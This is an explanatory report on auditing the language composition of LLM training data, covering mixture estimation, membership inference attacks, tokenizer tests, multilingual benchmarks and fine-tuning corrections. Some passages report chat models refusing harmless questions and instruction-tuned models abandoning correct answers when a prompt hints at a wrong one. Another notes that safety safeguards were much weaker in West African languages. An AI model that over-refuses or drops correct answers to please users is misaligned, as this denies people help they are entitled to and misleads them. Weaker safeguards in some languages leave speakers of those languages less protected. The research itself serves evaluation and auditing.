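The researchers tested the method on eight open models with published training mixtures. They scored each estimate by its overlap with the true mixture, calculated as 100% minus half the sum of the errors. The scores were 79% to 95% for six broad types of text, 62% to 66% for 17 narrower types, and 30% for 87 programming languages.

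A high overlap can hide very large errors in the small categories. The table shows the result for OLMo-3, a newer model the researchers held out until they had settled the details of the method. The overlap was 86%.

| Type of text | True share | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 76.9% | 75.4% |
| Books | 12.6% | 3.4% |
| Code from GitHub | 7.1% | 12.4% |
| Stack Exchange | 2.6% | 0.4% |
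| Scientific papers | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Wikipedia | 0.04% | 8.3% |

The estimate for Wikipedia is about 200 times too high. The score is also less impressive than it looks, because guessing that all the data came from web pages would have scored 77%. For OLMo-2, whose data was 95.5% web pages, the same guess would have scored 95.5%, higher than the method's 89%.

Luo and colleagues didn't test their method on natural languages, but they list multilingual corpora as future work. Most languages are easier to tell apart than C and C++, so the method might work better on them than on programming languages, though it would probably struggle with pairs like Indonesian and Malay. The prompt would also matter. When the researchers switched from neutral prompts to ones that asked for explanations, the overlap for OLMo-1B fell from 94% to 23%. An English prompt could distort a count of languages even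 more. The researchers also warn that fine-tuning can shift a model's output away from its pretraining mixture, a problem for anyone studying a commercial chatbot.

Small languages would be hard to measure even with a good prompt. If a model writes one text in 1,000 in Amharic, a sample of 100,000 contains about 100 Amharic texts. A classifier that mislabels 0.1% of the other texts as Amharic adds about 100 more, and a small mistake about that error rate would make the corrected estimate unreliable. In a test with small models trained on mixtures containing 5%, 10% and 20% toxic text, the estimates of the toxic share were 7.9%, 12.0% and 22.7%. An error of two or three percentage points is tolerable for shares of that size, but it would be larger than the entire share of most of the world's languages.

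With an open model, an auditor can also examine the parameters. In *WARP*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) compared fine-tuned models with their base models to see which kinds of text would have moved the parameters in the same direction. Their estimates of the fine-tuning mixture were off by an average of about 5 percentage points for one small model and 10 for another, compared with 15 for a guess of equal shares. The method could help identify the languages a company used in fine-tuning, but it isn't designed for pretraining, which starts from random parameters that developers rarely release.

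### Testing single documents

Membership inference means testing whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The simplest test measures the model's loss on the text, which tends to be lower if the model was trained on it. Other tests compare that loss with a second model's loss on the same text, or with the model's loss on slightly altered copies. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Min-K% Prob, which uses only the words to which the model assigned the lowest probabilities.

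*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) reports results for five such tests on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters and an open training corpus. It measures how often each test gave a document from the corpus a higher score than one from outside it, where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Results reached about 0.7 on computer code but were below 0.6 on every other kind of text. On Wikipedia articles, the best test reached 0.58 with the largest model.

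One reason is that a model usually reads most of its corpus only about once, so a single document has little effect on it. Another is that documents outside the corpus overlap with those inside it. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the outside Wikipedia articles also appeared in the corpus. Duan and colleagues think earlier tests seemed to work because they compared old articles with ones written after training. The two groups differ in topic and wording, so the tests could succeed by recognising newer text.

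Duan and colleagues found that the tests worked better on models trained on the same text several times. Developers often repeat text in small languages much more than English text, as mT5's developers did with Javanese, so documents in small languages may be easier to detect. This is only a guess, because Duan and colleagues didn't compare languages.

### Can anyone prove that a text was included?

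Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that better tests still wouldn't provide such proof. Suppose a Gujarati newspaper finds that a model predicts its articles suspiciously well. To use this as evidence, the newspaper has to know the test's false positive rate, the chance that it would give the same result for a model trained without the articles. The direct way to measure that rate is to train such models, but the newspaper doesn't know what else was in the corpus and couldn't afford the training.

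Researchers have tried to estimate the rate with text that the model can't have been trained on, such as newer articles or unpublished drafts. Newer articles differ from old ones in topic and style. Drafts aren't a fair comparison either, because publishing a text changes the rest of the web. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with Harry Potter. Even if J. K. Rowling had picked the hero's name at random from a list, a model that wasn't trained on the books would still assign a higher probability to the published name than to the rejected ones, because reviews, fan pages and encyclopedias use it.

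They accept three kinds of evidence that avoid this problem. The newspaper could hide a random nine-digit number in its pages before anyone crawls them. If the model assigns that number a higher probability than 99% of the other possible numbers, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, provided the number hasn't influenced anything else online. The newspaper could also watermark its text by slightly favouring words from a secret random list, then look for the same preference in the model's output. This watermark can be detected when as little as 5% of the training text carries it, but a single newspaper is unlikely to supply that much of a corpus. The third option is to get the model to reproduce a long and distinctive passage from a short prompt, which would be very unlikely if the model had not been trained on it.

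All three can show that a text was included, but a negative result doesn't show that it was left out. The first two also need preparation before the crawl, so they can't help with a model that already exists.

### Newer tests

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) developed a newer test of whether a document was in the training data, which needs only the model's written output. They give the model the start of a document, generate many continuations, and measure how many word sequences these share with the real one. On an existing benchmark that compares old articles with new ones, the test scored up to 0.64 with GPT-3.5 models, compared with 0.55 for an earlier test of this kind. Hallinan and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in time may have affected the result. GPT-4o resisted the test better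 than older models did.

*Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) describes a method that also uses the model's uncertainty about each prediction to try to distinguish text the model was trained on from text that is merely easy to predict. Both approaches still require knowing how a model trained without the text would have behaved.

Tokenizers partly avoid this problem because they are quick to rebuild. Hayase and colleagues built one from 10 gigabytes of text in about ten minutes. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) was the first study to test whether a set of documents had helped shape a tokenizer, and it found tokens distinctive enough for such a test in commercial tokenizers from OpenAI and DeepSeek. Rare strings are the strongest clues, because a common word will get its own token whatever the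 sample contains, but an obscure product name may get one only if the sample included a website that uses it constantly.

In *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026) built up to 20 comparison tokenizers, each from a random half of 4,133 English websites. They used these to judge which of the sites had been used to build a separate test tokenizer. Their scores rose from 0.75 with a vocabulary of 80,000 tokens to 0.875 with 200,000, about the size of GPT-4o's vocabulary. With the larger vocabulary, they identified 37% of the included sites at a false positive rate of 1%.

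The comparison tokenizers show what happens when a site is left out, which Zhang and colleagues considered impractical to test with a large model. But Jain and colleagues built them from the same pool of websites as the test tokenizer, using the same procedure. An outsider would have to guess what the rest of a company's sample looked like. The result would also apply only to the tokenizer, and the company may have trained the model on different text.

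### From single documents to proportions

Even a perfect test of whether a document was in the corpus would show the language mix only if the auditor chose the right documents to test. Suppose the auditor draws 1,000 documents at random from all the A documents on the web and 1,000 from all the B documents. In the invented example, the test would show that about 500 of the A documents and 50 of the B documents were in the corpus, which gives the inclusion probabilities of 0.5 and 0.05. Multiplying each probability by the number of documents on the web in that language gives the number in the corpus, and from those numbers the auditor can calculate B's share, 0.99%.

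If the auditor took both samples from Wikipedia instead, nearly every document might be in the corpus, and the two languages would appear equally well covered. A sample from Common Crawl would contain nothing from the forum that blocks crawlers. The auditor would therefore need a good random sample of the web in every language, which nobody has. The test also wouldn't show how many times the model had trained on each document, so it couldn't recover the mixture weights.

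A comparison by Luo and colleagues shows how the choice of documents can determine the answer. They ran 11 existing detection methods on 5,000 documents of each of the six broad types, and took each type's share of the positive results as its share of the corpus. The overlaps for OLMo-1B were between 29% and 48%, while a guess of equal shares would have scored about 36%. Because they tested the same number of documents of each type, a method that detected members equally well in every type would have produced equal shares, whatever the corpus's actual mix.

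Imperfect tests add another error. Suppose a test detects 37% of included documents and wrongly flags 1% of the others, and that 5% of B's documents are in the corpus. The test will then flag 2.8% of a random sample of B. An auditor who knows both rates can recover the true 5%, but one who thinks the false positive rate is 2% will estimate 2.3%. The objection from Zhang and colleagues therefore applies to estimates of proportions as well as to proofs about single texts.

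### What remains of the audit claim

For large languages, outsiders can partly establish how far an undisclosed corpus departed from its target. Hindi made up an estimated 1.4% of the sample used to train GPT-4o's tokenizer, or about 2.1% of the part that wasn't code, while Hindi speakers make up 7.5% of the world's population. A moderate error in the estimate would not close this gap. It is still uncertain whether the model's own training corpus had a similar share of Hindi.

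For small languages, the claim is nearly correct. An estimate of 0.0% for Amharic or Swahili could mean any share below 0.05%. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, that range runs from zero to 5 billion tokens, and the upper end is more than six times the unique Swahili text in the ATLAS collection.

None of these methods can recover the filtering rules. A corpus with 5,000 documents in language B produces the same estimates whether the crawler missed the others, the language classifier mislabelled them or a word list removed them. Luo and colleagues found that their method couldn't even separate Common Crawl from C4, which is a filtered version of it. When they treated the two as separate categories, the overlap for one Llama model fell from 95% to 42%.

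Excluded dialects are equally hard to find. The tokenizer method can detect a dialect only if the auditor supplies text in it, and varieties of one language share most of their common letter pairs. When Hayase and colleagues tried to separate five kinds of English text, such as books and web pages, the typical error was about 1.3 percentage points, even with samples from the same sources as the developer's. African American Language made up less than 0.2% of documents in most of the open corpora that Deas and colleagues examined, so with an error of that size an auditor could not tell whether it had been included or removed. Testing how well a model handles the dialect may be more informative, although a poor result could have other causes.

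## What do language tests reveal about the training data?

Anyone who can send questions to a model can test how well it works in a language, even without access to its tokenizer or parameters. The two main ways to compare languages are translated tests and native tests. A translated test uses the same questions in every language, so no language gets easier topics. For a native test, speakers write the questions in their own language, often about their own country. These questions cover local subjects much better, but a Swedish set and a Khmer set may not be equally hard.

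Developers mostly publish results on translated tests, especially MMLU, a large set of English multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects. OpenAI had professional translators put it into 13 languages to test GPT-5, according to MultiLingual's *GPT-5*. Another version, Global-MMLU, covers 42.

### How large are the gaps now?

The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (August 2026) compares the number of speakers of each language with the number of web addresses in it. Languages of poorer countries are underrepresented even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers. The World Bank concludes that models are often not accurate or nuanced enough to be useful in those countries, but it gives no test scores. A longer World Bank article, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Mahler, Wang and Weber, 2026), bases a similar statement on a 2024 paper, and models have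 improved a great deal since then.

Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page for software developers, gives recent Global-MMLU scores as percentages of the same model's score in English. The table shows six of the 14 languages other than English.

| Model | Spanish | Chinese (simplified) | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
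| Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.2% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 98.1% | 97.7% | 96.6% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

On this test, Fable 5.2, the strongest of the four, has nearly closed the gap in all 14 languages. Even in Yoruba, the remaining gap is smaller than the 1.7% of questions that Anthropic may have left out of a score because a safety filter blocked them or the model didn't answer.

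The smaller models still lag in Swahili and Yoruba, and a relative score can make a gap look minor. If Haiku 5.5 got 90% of the English questions right, a relative score of 87.0% would mean it got about 78% right in Yoruba. Its error rate would be about 22% in Yoruba, more than double the 10% in English.

Artificial Analysis' *Multilingual AI Model Benchmark* reports independent scores for slightly older models, using an index that includes a shorter version of Global-MMLU. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 95 in English and 94 in Chinese, Hindi, Spanish and French, and averaged 93 across all languages. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 95 in English and 92 in Hindi.

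Gaps between English and other languages used to be far larger. On one test in the 2024 GPT-4o system card, OpenAI reported that GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 80.3% in English and 6.1% in Amharic, while the newer GPT-4o mini scored 93.9% and 42.7%. Neither Anthropic nor Artificial Analysis lists Amharic, so their figures don't show whether scores in Amharic have caught up too. Anthropic's table leaves out 27 of the 42 languages in Global-MMLU.

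### Different corpora can give the same score

Yoruba was the smallest language in mC4, so a relative score of 98.5% is surprising. Anthropic may have found far more Yoruba text than earlier developers did, or repeated what it had many times. The model may instead have learned most of what it needed from English, and the score alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

Loss is a finer measure than a test score, but different corpora can still produce the same loss. Under the ATLAS law, a model's loss in a language depends on its number of parameters and its effective data, which is the amount of fresh text in that language that would be as useful as the whole training mixture. Two models of the same size should therefore have the same loss if their effective data is equal, even if their corpora differ.

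Each of the invented mixtures below has 4 billion tokens of effective data. The related-language mixture is the example from earlier, and the other two use the same discount for text in other languages. Here λ, the rate at which repeated text loses its value, is 0.5.

| | Related-language mixture | Fresh-text mixture | Repeated-text mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique text in the target language | 1 billion tokens | 3 billion tokens | 1.2 billion tokens |
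| Times the model reads it | 1 | 1 | 3.8 |
| Text in a related language | 20 billion tokens | none | none |
| Text in other languages | 500 billion tokens | 500 billion tokens | 500 billion tokens |
| Target language's share of training | 0.19% | 0.60% | 0.90% |
| Effective data | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 billion | 3 + 0 + 1 = 4 billion | 3 + 0 + 1 = 4 billion |

The target language's share of training differs almost fivefold between these mixtures, yet the law predicts the same loss for all of them. An auditor who measured that loss perfectly would still have one equation with several unknowns. The model's parameter count is often unknown too, because many developers of closed models don't publish it.

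The mixtures also need different fixes. Suppose the developer trains for another billion tokens on the same target-language text. That adds about 0.8 billion tokens of effective data to the related-language mixture and 0.9 billion to the fresh-text mixture, but only 0.2 billion to the repeated-text mixture. A developer with the repeated-text mixture mainly needs new documents, but couldn't tell that from the loss.

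### Gaps that don't come from the corpus

A low score may have little to do with pretraining. *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) tested 11 models on questions that native speakers of 31 languages wrote about topics of local interest, with 500 questions per language. The best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gave the exact expected answer 34% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 27% across the languages but scored only 5% in English. The English score was low because the researchers couldn't get the model to answer in a format that their scoring program could read, and obviously not because its corpus was short of English.

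Fine-tuning can change scores too. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B averaged 34.3%, while the chat version, which had the same pretraining, averaged 27.7%. Hupkes and Bogoychev think the chat models did worse partly because they refused harmless questions and followed the instructions poorly. The base models were also given five worked examples that the chat models weren't, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

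If developers fine-tune mainly in English, problems like these could be worse in other languages. Baluta (2026) suggests in *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* that feedback from mostly English-speaking annotators may affect the quality, length and tone of answers in other languages. Tech Policy Press' *The Multilingual AI Gap Is Not Closing. It Is Being Rebranded* describes a 2026 test in which safeguards against harmful requests held in English but were much weaker in West African languages. Developers teach models to refuse such requests mostly after pretraining, so the pretraining corpus is unlikely to be the only cause.

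Translation errors in the test are another possible cause. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler et al., 2026) found that these errors were associated with lower accuracy, even after controlling for whether the model could answer the English version. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) reports that Global-MMLU's questions and answers were translated separately, which produced grammatical mismatches in languages such as Ukrainian. A mismatch can also make a question easier. If a sentence needs a feminine noun and only one of the four options is feminine, a model can pick that option without knowing the subject.

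Even a good translation can change the result. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) reports how 25 models answered the same questions in English, in a human translation and in a language model's translation. On Belebele, a reading test, accuracy was 98.8% in English, 94.1% with the human translation and 97.7% with the language model's. On XNLI, which tests whether models can judge if one sentence follows from another, the figures were 91.2%, 81.2% and 87.1%. Switching to the language model's translation removed about three quarters of the gap with English on Belebele and more than half of it on XNLI, without any change to the models tested.

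The likely reason is that language models translate closely, which produces text that other models find easier than what people write. A developer who tests with such translations could report a smaller gap than users experience with their own writing. Older translation software had the opposite effect in MultiLoKo. All 11 models did worse on average with Google's translations than with human ones, and Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that mistranslation made some questions unanswerable.

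Test questions can also leak into the training data. Suppose a model can work out 90% of a test in English and 70% in Yoruba, and has also memorised the answers to a fifth of the English questions. It then scores 92% in English. Its Yoruba score stays at 70% if it recognises the memorised questions only in English, but rises to 76% if it also recognises them in Yoruba. The measured gap is therefore 22 or 16 points, while the true gap is 20.

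Hupkes and Bogoychev guard against leaks by keeping half of their questions private. Models averaged 24% on the public half and 21% on the private half. But the private questions come from less popular Wikipedia pages, so the difference doesn't measure leakage.

The tokenizer matters most when length is limited. Amharic takes several times as many tokens as English, so a model that writes out its reasoning may reach the limit in Amharic on a problem it could finish in English.

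A model can avoid this disadvantage by reasoning in English, which may also make it easier to use what it learned from English text. Its score in Yoruba then depends largely on whether it understood the question. Two models pretrained on the same text could get different scores because they reason in different languages, and developers can influence which language a model reasons in through later training. Anthropic's scores come from runs at the highest reasoning effort, so the gaps may be larger at the faster settings that many people use.

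### What a good score can hide

A high score also doesn't prove that a language was well represented. *BertaQA* (2024) tests models on the same questions in Basque and English, some about Basque culture and some about the wider world. Most models did worse in Basque on both kinds, but many still did fairly well on the questions about the wider world, despite having little ability in Basque.

MultiLoKo also includes translations of its English questions into the other 30 languages, so researchers can compare translated and local questions. GPT-4o's scores on the two sets differed by up to 22 points in one direction and up to 14 in the other, depending on the language. The average difference was only 0.35 points because these differences nearly cancelled out, so the average doesn't show how well translated questions can replace local ones in a particular language. Both sets ranked the models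 in the same order, but the translated questions weren't good enough for deciding which languages needed work.

These models are old now, and the local questions may be harder in some languages than in others. Tagalog had the second-highest average score of the 31 languages, ahead of many with far more text online, and Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that its questions were easier. A low score could likewise mean that the writers had set hard questions.

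*Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent evidence from 29 models tested in Danish, Estonian, Lithuanian, Norwegian and Swedish. It compares how translated MMLU and native tests rank the models. Translated MMLU agreed with Skolprov, a set of questions from Swedish university entrance and professional exams, on which of two models was better about 95% of the time. It agreed with SwedishFacts, which covers Swedish people and events, about 76% of the time. Chance agreement would be 50%.

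Strong models tend to do well on every test, so some agreement between scores is inevitable. The researchers therefore tried to predict each native score from the model's size and its reading score in the language, then checked whether adding the translated MMLU score improved the prediction. The translated score explained a further 12.8% of the variation between models on Skolprov but gave no significant improvement on SwedishFacts.

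SwedishFacts was also the only test without multiple-choice answers, so its format may explain part of the difference. A translated test can still be useful when the subject matter is local. Translated MMLU was a good guide to how the models ranked on 3,600 quiz questions from Norway's public broadcaster, many of them about Norwegian culture and geography. But matching rankings don't show that any of the models can answer most questions about Norway correctly. The two rankings could be identical even if every model scored half as high on Norway as on physics.

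Much local knowledge may not be available in English. *MSQA* (2026) is a set of factual questions written in several languages. A search found direct evidence in English for the answers to only 43 of its 913 non-English questions. On the French questions, a small model built mainly for French scored 13.1, while a general multilingual model of the same size scored 3.6. The researchers take this as a sign that cultural knowledge depends on local training data, but they call the comparison a trend, not a controlled experiment. They knew beforehand which model specialised in French. An auditor with only the two scores couldn't have worked out how much French text either model was trained on.

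Native tests may still miss dialects. Thellmann and colleagues asked annotators what kind of knowledge each of 500 questions from their native tests required. A majority chose knowledge of a dialect for only three questions. A model could fail all three and still score 99.4%, so leaving the northern dialect of language B out of a corpus would barely affect the score on a test like this.

Multiple-choice tests also reveal little about ordinary usage, because the model only has to pick an answer. Translated maths problems require some writing, but *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) argues that these problems mostly measure mathematical ability. *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) finds that when models write at length, their text often has the typical features of a translation, especially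 in languages other than English. Those features could put off a native speaker without lowering the model's score on MMLU.

Translated tests agree only moderately with the judgments of local speakers. *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar* (2026) cites a correlation of 0.47, far lower than for native tests. Anthropic reports near-perfect scores in its table, but also states in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 that "Output quality varies by language."

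### Auditing the service instead of the corpus

A regulator can directly test whether Yoruba speakers get worse answers than English speakers. The test needs realistic questions, careful translations and the settings people normally use. If the Yoruba answers are worse, the service is unequal, whatever the cause.

Tests can also narrow down the causes of low scores. When Hupkes and Bogoychev translated each language's local questions into English, Bengali rose from 26th to 4th in the ranking of scores. The models seem to have known many of the facts but handled Bengali badly. If they had done equally badly in English, missing knowledge would have been a more likely explanation, though the questions might have been unusually hard.

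This still doesn't show whether the facts about Bengal came from English pages, Bengali pages or both. Hupkes and Bogoychev say that, without the training data, they can't tell which models are better at transferring knowledge from one language to another. A model that seems good at it may just have seen more of the relevant facts in English.

A low score in a language such as Amharic doesn't show whether the model needs more documents, a better tokenizer or fine-tuning. The developer can find out by making one change at a time and testing again. A downstream user with an open model can do some of this too, but an outsider who can only send queries can't.

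Most languages don't get even this much testing. Belebele, one of the broadest tests, covers 122 language varieties, less than 2% of the number of spoken languages. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that existing evaluations largely leave out most languages. Cost is part of the problem. Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025) write in *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* that researchers in parts of Africa and Southeast Asia struggle to afford even to test existing models. Using another model to mark the answers is cheaper, but that model is probably least reliable in the languages with the least text.

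## How much can fine-tuning and other late corrections change?

A developer whose model answers badly in Amharic can try several fixes that need little or no new raw text. All of them cost far less than pretraining again, and some don't require having seen the corpus. Each addresses a different part of the skew.

| Correction | Part of the skew it addresses | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on instructions | Too few examples of good answers in a language | Anyone with the model's parameters |
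| Reweighting examples | Too little influence for text already in the training data | Anyone with that data |
| Merging models | Skills spread over separate models | Anyone with the parameters of both |
| Translating at the time of use | Poor reading and writing in a language | Anyone who can query the model |
| Retrieving text at the time of use | Missing facts | Anyone who can query the model |

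### Learning how to answer

Instruction fine-tuning teaches a base model to respond to requests instead of just continuing a text. According to *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), a study of Basque, training after pretraining has widened the gap between languages. Adding examples in more languages should narrow that part of the gap. *Aya Model* (2024) extended instruction fine-tuning to 101 languages, through a project with more than 3,000 contributors from 110 countries.

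Another Basque experiment suggests what such examples do. *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (2025) tested Latxa, a family of models already adapted to Basque. The base model averaged 2.98 when asked directly and 3.99 when the prompt also contained worked examples. The fine-tuned version scored 4.57. But the base model already scored 4.59 for keeping to the right language, so fine-tuning had mainly taught it how to respond.

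Fine-tuning data can also have its own skew. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label 5.6 million texts for cultural content, such as holidays, food and social norms. It found such content in 65% of a sample from a multilingual pretraining corpus, 12% of the prompts in an instruction set and under 1% of those in a reasoning set. Much of the fall is due to maths, which made up 42% of the instruction prompts and 89% of the reasoning prompts. But the share also fell within subjects, for example from 88% to 49% in the humanities and arts. The comparison probably exaggerates the fall, because the model labelled whole documents in the pretraining sample but only the prompts in the other sets.

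### Does bias survive fine-tuning?

Researchers have long disagreed about whether fine-tuning removes what a model learned in pretraining. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) tested this on image classifiers in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* They added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in a pretraining set, then fine-tuned the models on other images without squares. The fine-tuned models were still more likely to misclassify a test image when a square was added to it. The effect was stronger when the researchers froze every layer except the last, and weaker when they let all the layers change.

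The simplest kind of classifier shows how this can happen. It multiplies each feature of an image by a weight and adds up the results. Each training step then changes the weights by

change = step size × (correct answer − prediction) × features

If the value for "yellow square" is 0 in every fine-tuning image, a weight of 3 on yellow squares stays at 3 however long fine-tuning lasts, because every update to it is 0. The weight can change only if the fine-tuning data contains squares. When Salman and colleagues added squares at random to fine-tuning images of every class, the bias disappeared if all the layers could change, but not if most were frozen.

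Wang and Russakovsky (2023) replied in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*. They let every layer change and found that models could inherit a bias, but that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data could correct it. In a test on photographs of faces, raising women's share of the images with a given attribute from 20% to 30% cut the bias almost in half and kept performance high. Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues reached a different conclusion because Salman's team froze layers.

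That explains only some of the earlier results. Salman and colleagues also trained a classifier on photographs in which dogs, but not cats, always appeared with people, and then fine-tuned it on photographs without people. Even when every layer was fine-tuned, the classifier was still more likely to predict a dog when a person was in the picture. This helps reconcile the two papers, since fine-tuning the whole network on data that contradicts a bias can remove it, while fine-tuning on data that merely lacks the bias can leave it in place.

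### Where language models get their biases

Early work on language models mostly attributed bias after fine-tuning to the fine-tuning data. Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, fine-tuned a small model, BERT, to guess people's occupations from online biographies. The make-up of the biographies explained more of the gender bias in its guesses than the base model's bias did. Balancing the numbers of men's and women's biographies made no difference, but deleting the 75 words most closely associated with "he" and "she" reduced the bias. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024) lists six earlier studies that found no correlation between bias before and after fine-tuning for a specific task.

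But most people now prompt a general model instead of training it on their task. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found that a model's original biases correlated strongly with its biases after prompting, with correlations of at least 0.94 for gender in one task and 0.69 for religion in another. None of the tested prompts designed to reduce bias worked consistently.

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) swapped the instruction data of two models to separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning. They fine-tuned each base model on each dataset three times and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with "90% survival" to one with "10% mortality". Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. On a scale where 1 means perfectly distinct groups and 0 means no grouping,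 grouping the models by pretraining scored 0.104 and grouping them by instruction data scored 0.028. Two other base models showed the same pattern. However, even 0.104 is a weak grouping, and the main pair of models also differed in design, so their pretraining text may not fully explain the result.

In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) followed an open model, Olmo 3, through each stage of training. They asked it for arbitrary choices, such as a random popular butterfly, and looked for answers that it repeated far too often. They called a bias deep if the model kept giving the same answer when they set the question in other everyday situations, and shallow if the bias depended on the wording. The share of questions with deep biases rose from 9.8% in the base model to 12.6% in the final model, while the share with shallow biases rose from 8.0% to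 38.9%.

Further fine-tuning for variety reduced deep biases by 4.5 percentage points and shallow ones by 10.3, so Vo and colleagues conclude that deep biases are harder to remove. But if the shares started at 10.8% and 25.0%, which they measured after the first round of fine-tuning, the further round would have reduced both by about the same proportion, two fifths.

Other biases mostly appear after pretraining. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) measured how often models abandon an answer they know is right when the prompt hints at a wrong one. The rate rose from 5.3% in a base model to 57.7% after instruction tuning. The base models' internal activity already contained a trace of the tendency, which later training made three to five times stronger.

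Fine-tuning can also hide a bias without removing it. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reviews evidence that fine-tuned models often express less open prejudice, while subtler associations may persist. In *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), the parts of Olmo 3 most associated with social bias stayed in much the same layers throughout instruction tuning. Pretraining therefore has a lasting influence on many biases, but it doesn't determine how the finished model behaves.

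### Why a missing language is different

Most of these experiments test whether a model stops doing something it has learned. A model that has hardly seen a language has nothing to unlearn, so evidence that biases persist doesn't show that its weakness in the language will persist. Evidence that biases can be overwritten also gives little reason to expect fine-tuning to fix that weakness. Wang and Russakovsky corrected some biases with about a thousand images, but their models could already recognise faces, hair and glasses, so fine-tuning only had to change how the models used those features.

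Wang and Russakovsky also counted underrepresentation as bias, and this is closer to the problem of missing languages. But a face from an underrepresented group has the same basic parts as any other face, while a new language has thousands of words that a model can't guess, though related languages help with some of them. A fine-tuning set of 5,000 examples at 2,000 bytes each holds 10 megabytes of text. One of the small *Goldfish* models trained on that much text kept repeating "the best way".

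The comparison works better for dialects that a model has learned but rarely produces. If B's corpus had included some northern documents, the model might have learned the northern verb ending but still produced the southern one more often. A few thousand northern examples could change that. In the original example, none of the northern documents reached the corpus, so the model would have to learn the whole dialect from those few thousand examples.

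### Does reweighting work in neural networks?

Importance weighting gives underrepresented examples more influence without adding any text. It works well for simple statistical models, but Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that its effect on neural networks can fade. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights that made one class count up to 256 times as much as the other. The weights strongly affected the networks' answers early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the images, networks trained with very different class weights gave similar answers. The effect also faded when they fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases.

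The reason is that a large network can eventually classify every training example correctly. After that, it can keep lowering its loss by becoming more confident. Suppose an example's loss is e^(−m), where m measures how confidently the network gives the right answer. Giving the example a weight of 10 changes its loss to

10 × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − 2.3))

The weight has the same effect as lowering m by 2.3, which matters a lot when m is 3 but hardly at all when m is 300. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* that when a simple linear model can separate the classes perfectly, weights change how fast training approaches its final solution but not the solution itself. If the model can't separate them perfectly, the weights do affect the final solution.

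Next-word prediction is usually like the second case, because the same words can have many continuations. Suppose a sentence opening appears 100 times in a corpus, followed by a southern verb ending 90 times and a northern one 10 times. If nothing in the opening reveals the dialect, the model minimises its loss by giving the northern ending a probability of 10%. Giving each northern example a weight of 9 raises that probability to 90 / (90 + 90), or 50%. More training won't remove the difference between these two results unless the model memorises the individual sentences.

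Language models are also trained on most of their text only about once, so training ends long before they could memorise it all. Chung and colleagues got different test scores when they changed the mixture weights, which have much the same effect as importance weights. Languages with little text are an exception. A model trained on the same Javanese pages dozens of times may start to memorise them, and the extra weight could then lose its effect where it is needed most. Fine-tuning often repeats its data several times too. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored some of the effect of importance weights, although it isn't clear how to choose the right amount.

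### Translating and retrieving text

A user can avoid some of a model's weakness in a language by translating the question into English and the answer back. This helps when the model has the relevant knowledge but can't use it well in the original language, as with the Bengali questions in MultiLoKo.

Toukmaji and Flanigan (2025), in *Prompt, Translate, Fine-Tune, Re-Initialize, or Instruction-Tune?*, compared further training with prompting and translation in Hausa, Luganda, Kinyarwanda, Burmese and Thai, using three small models trained mainly on English. Translating, or just including examples in the prompt, usually beat methods that trained the model further, including fine-tuning on machine-translated instructions. The extra training made the models worse at predicting text in the target language and at copying the answer format from the examples. They attribute this to catastrophic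 forgetting, in which new training damages old skills. The models date from 2023, and current models with more multilingual training may respond better to further training.

Translation still depends on having enough text in the language, because the translation model also had to learn it from examples. The translator Toukmaji and Flanigan used covers about 200 languages, and for most others a user may not find a usable one. Even a good translator may lose a form of address or a legal term with no English equivalent, and the final answer may read like a translation.

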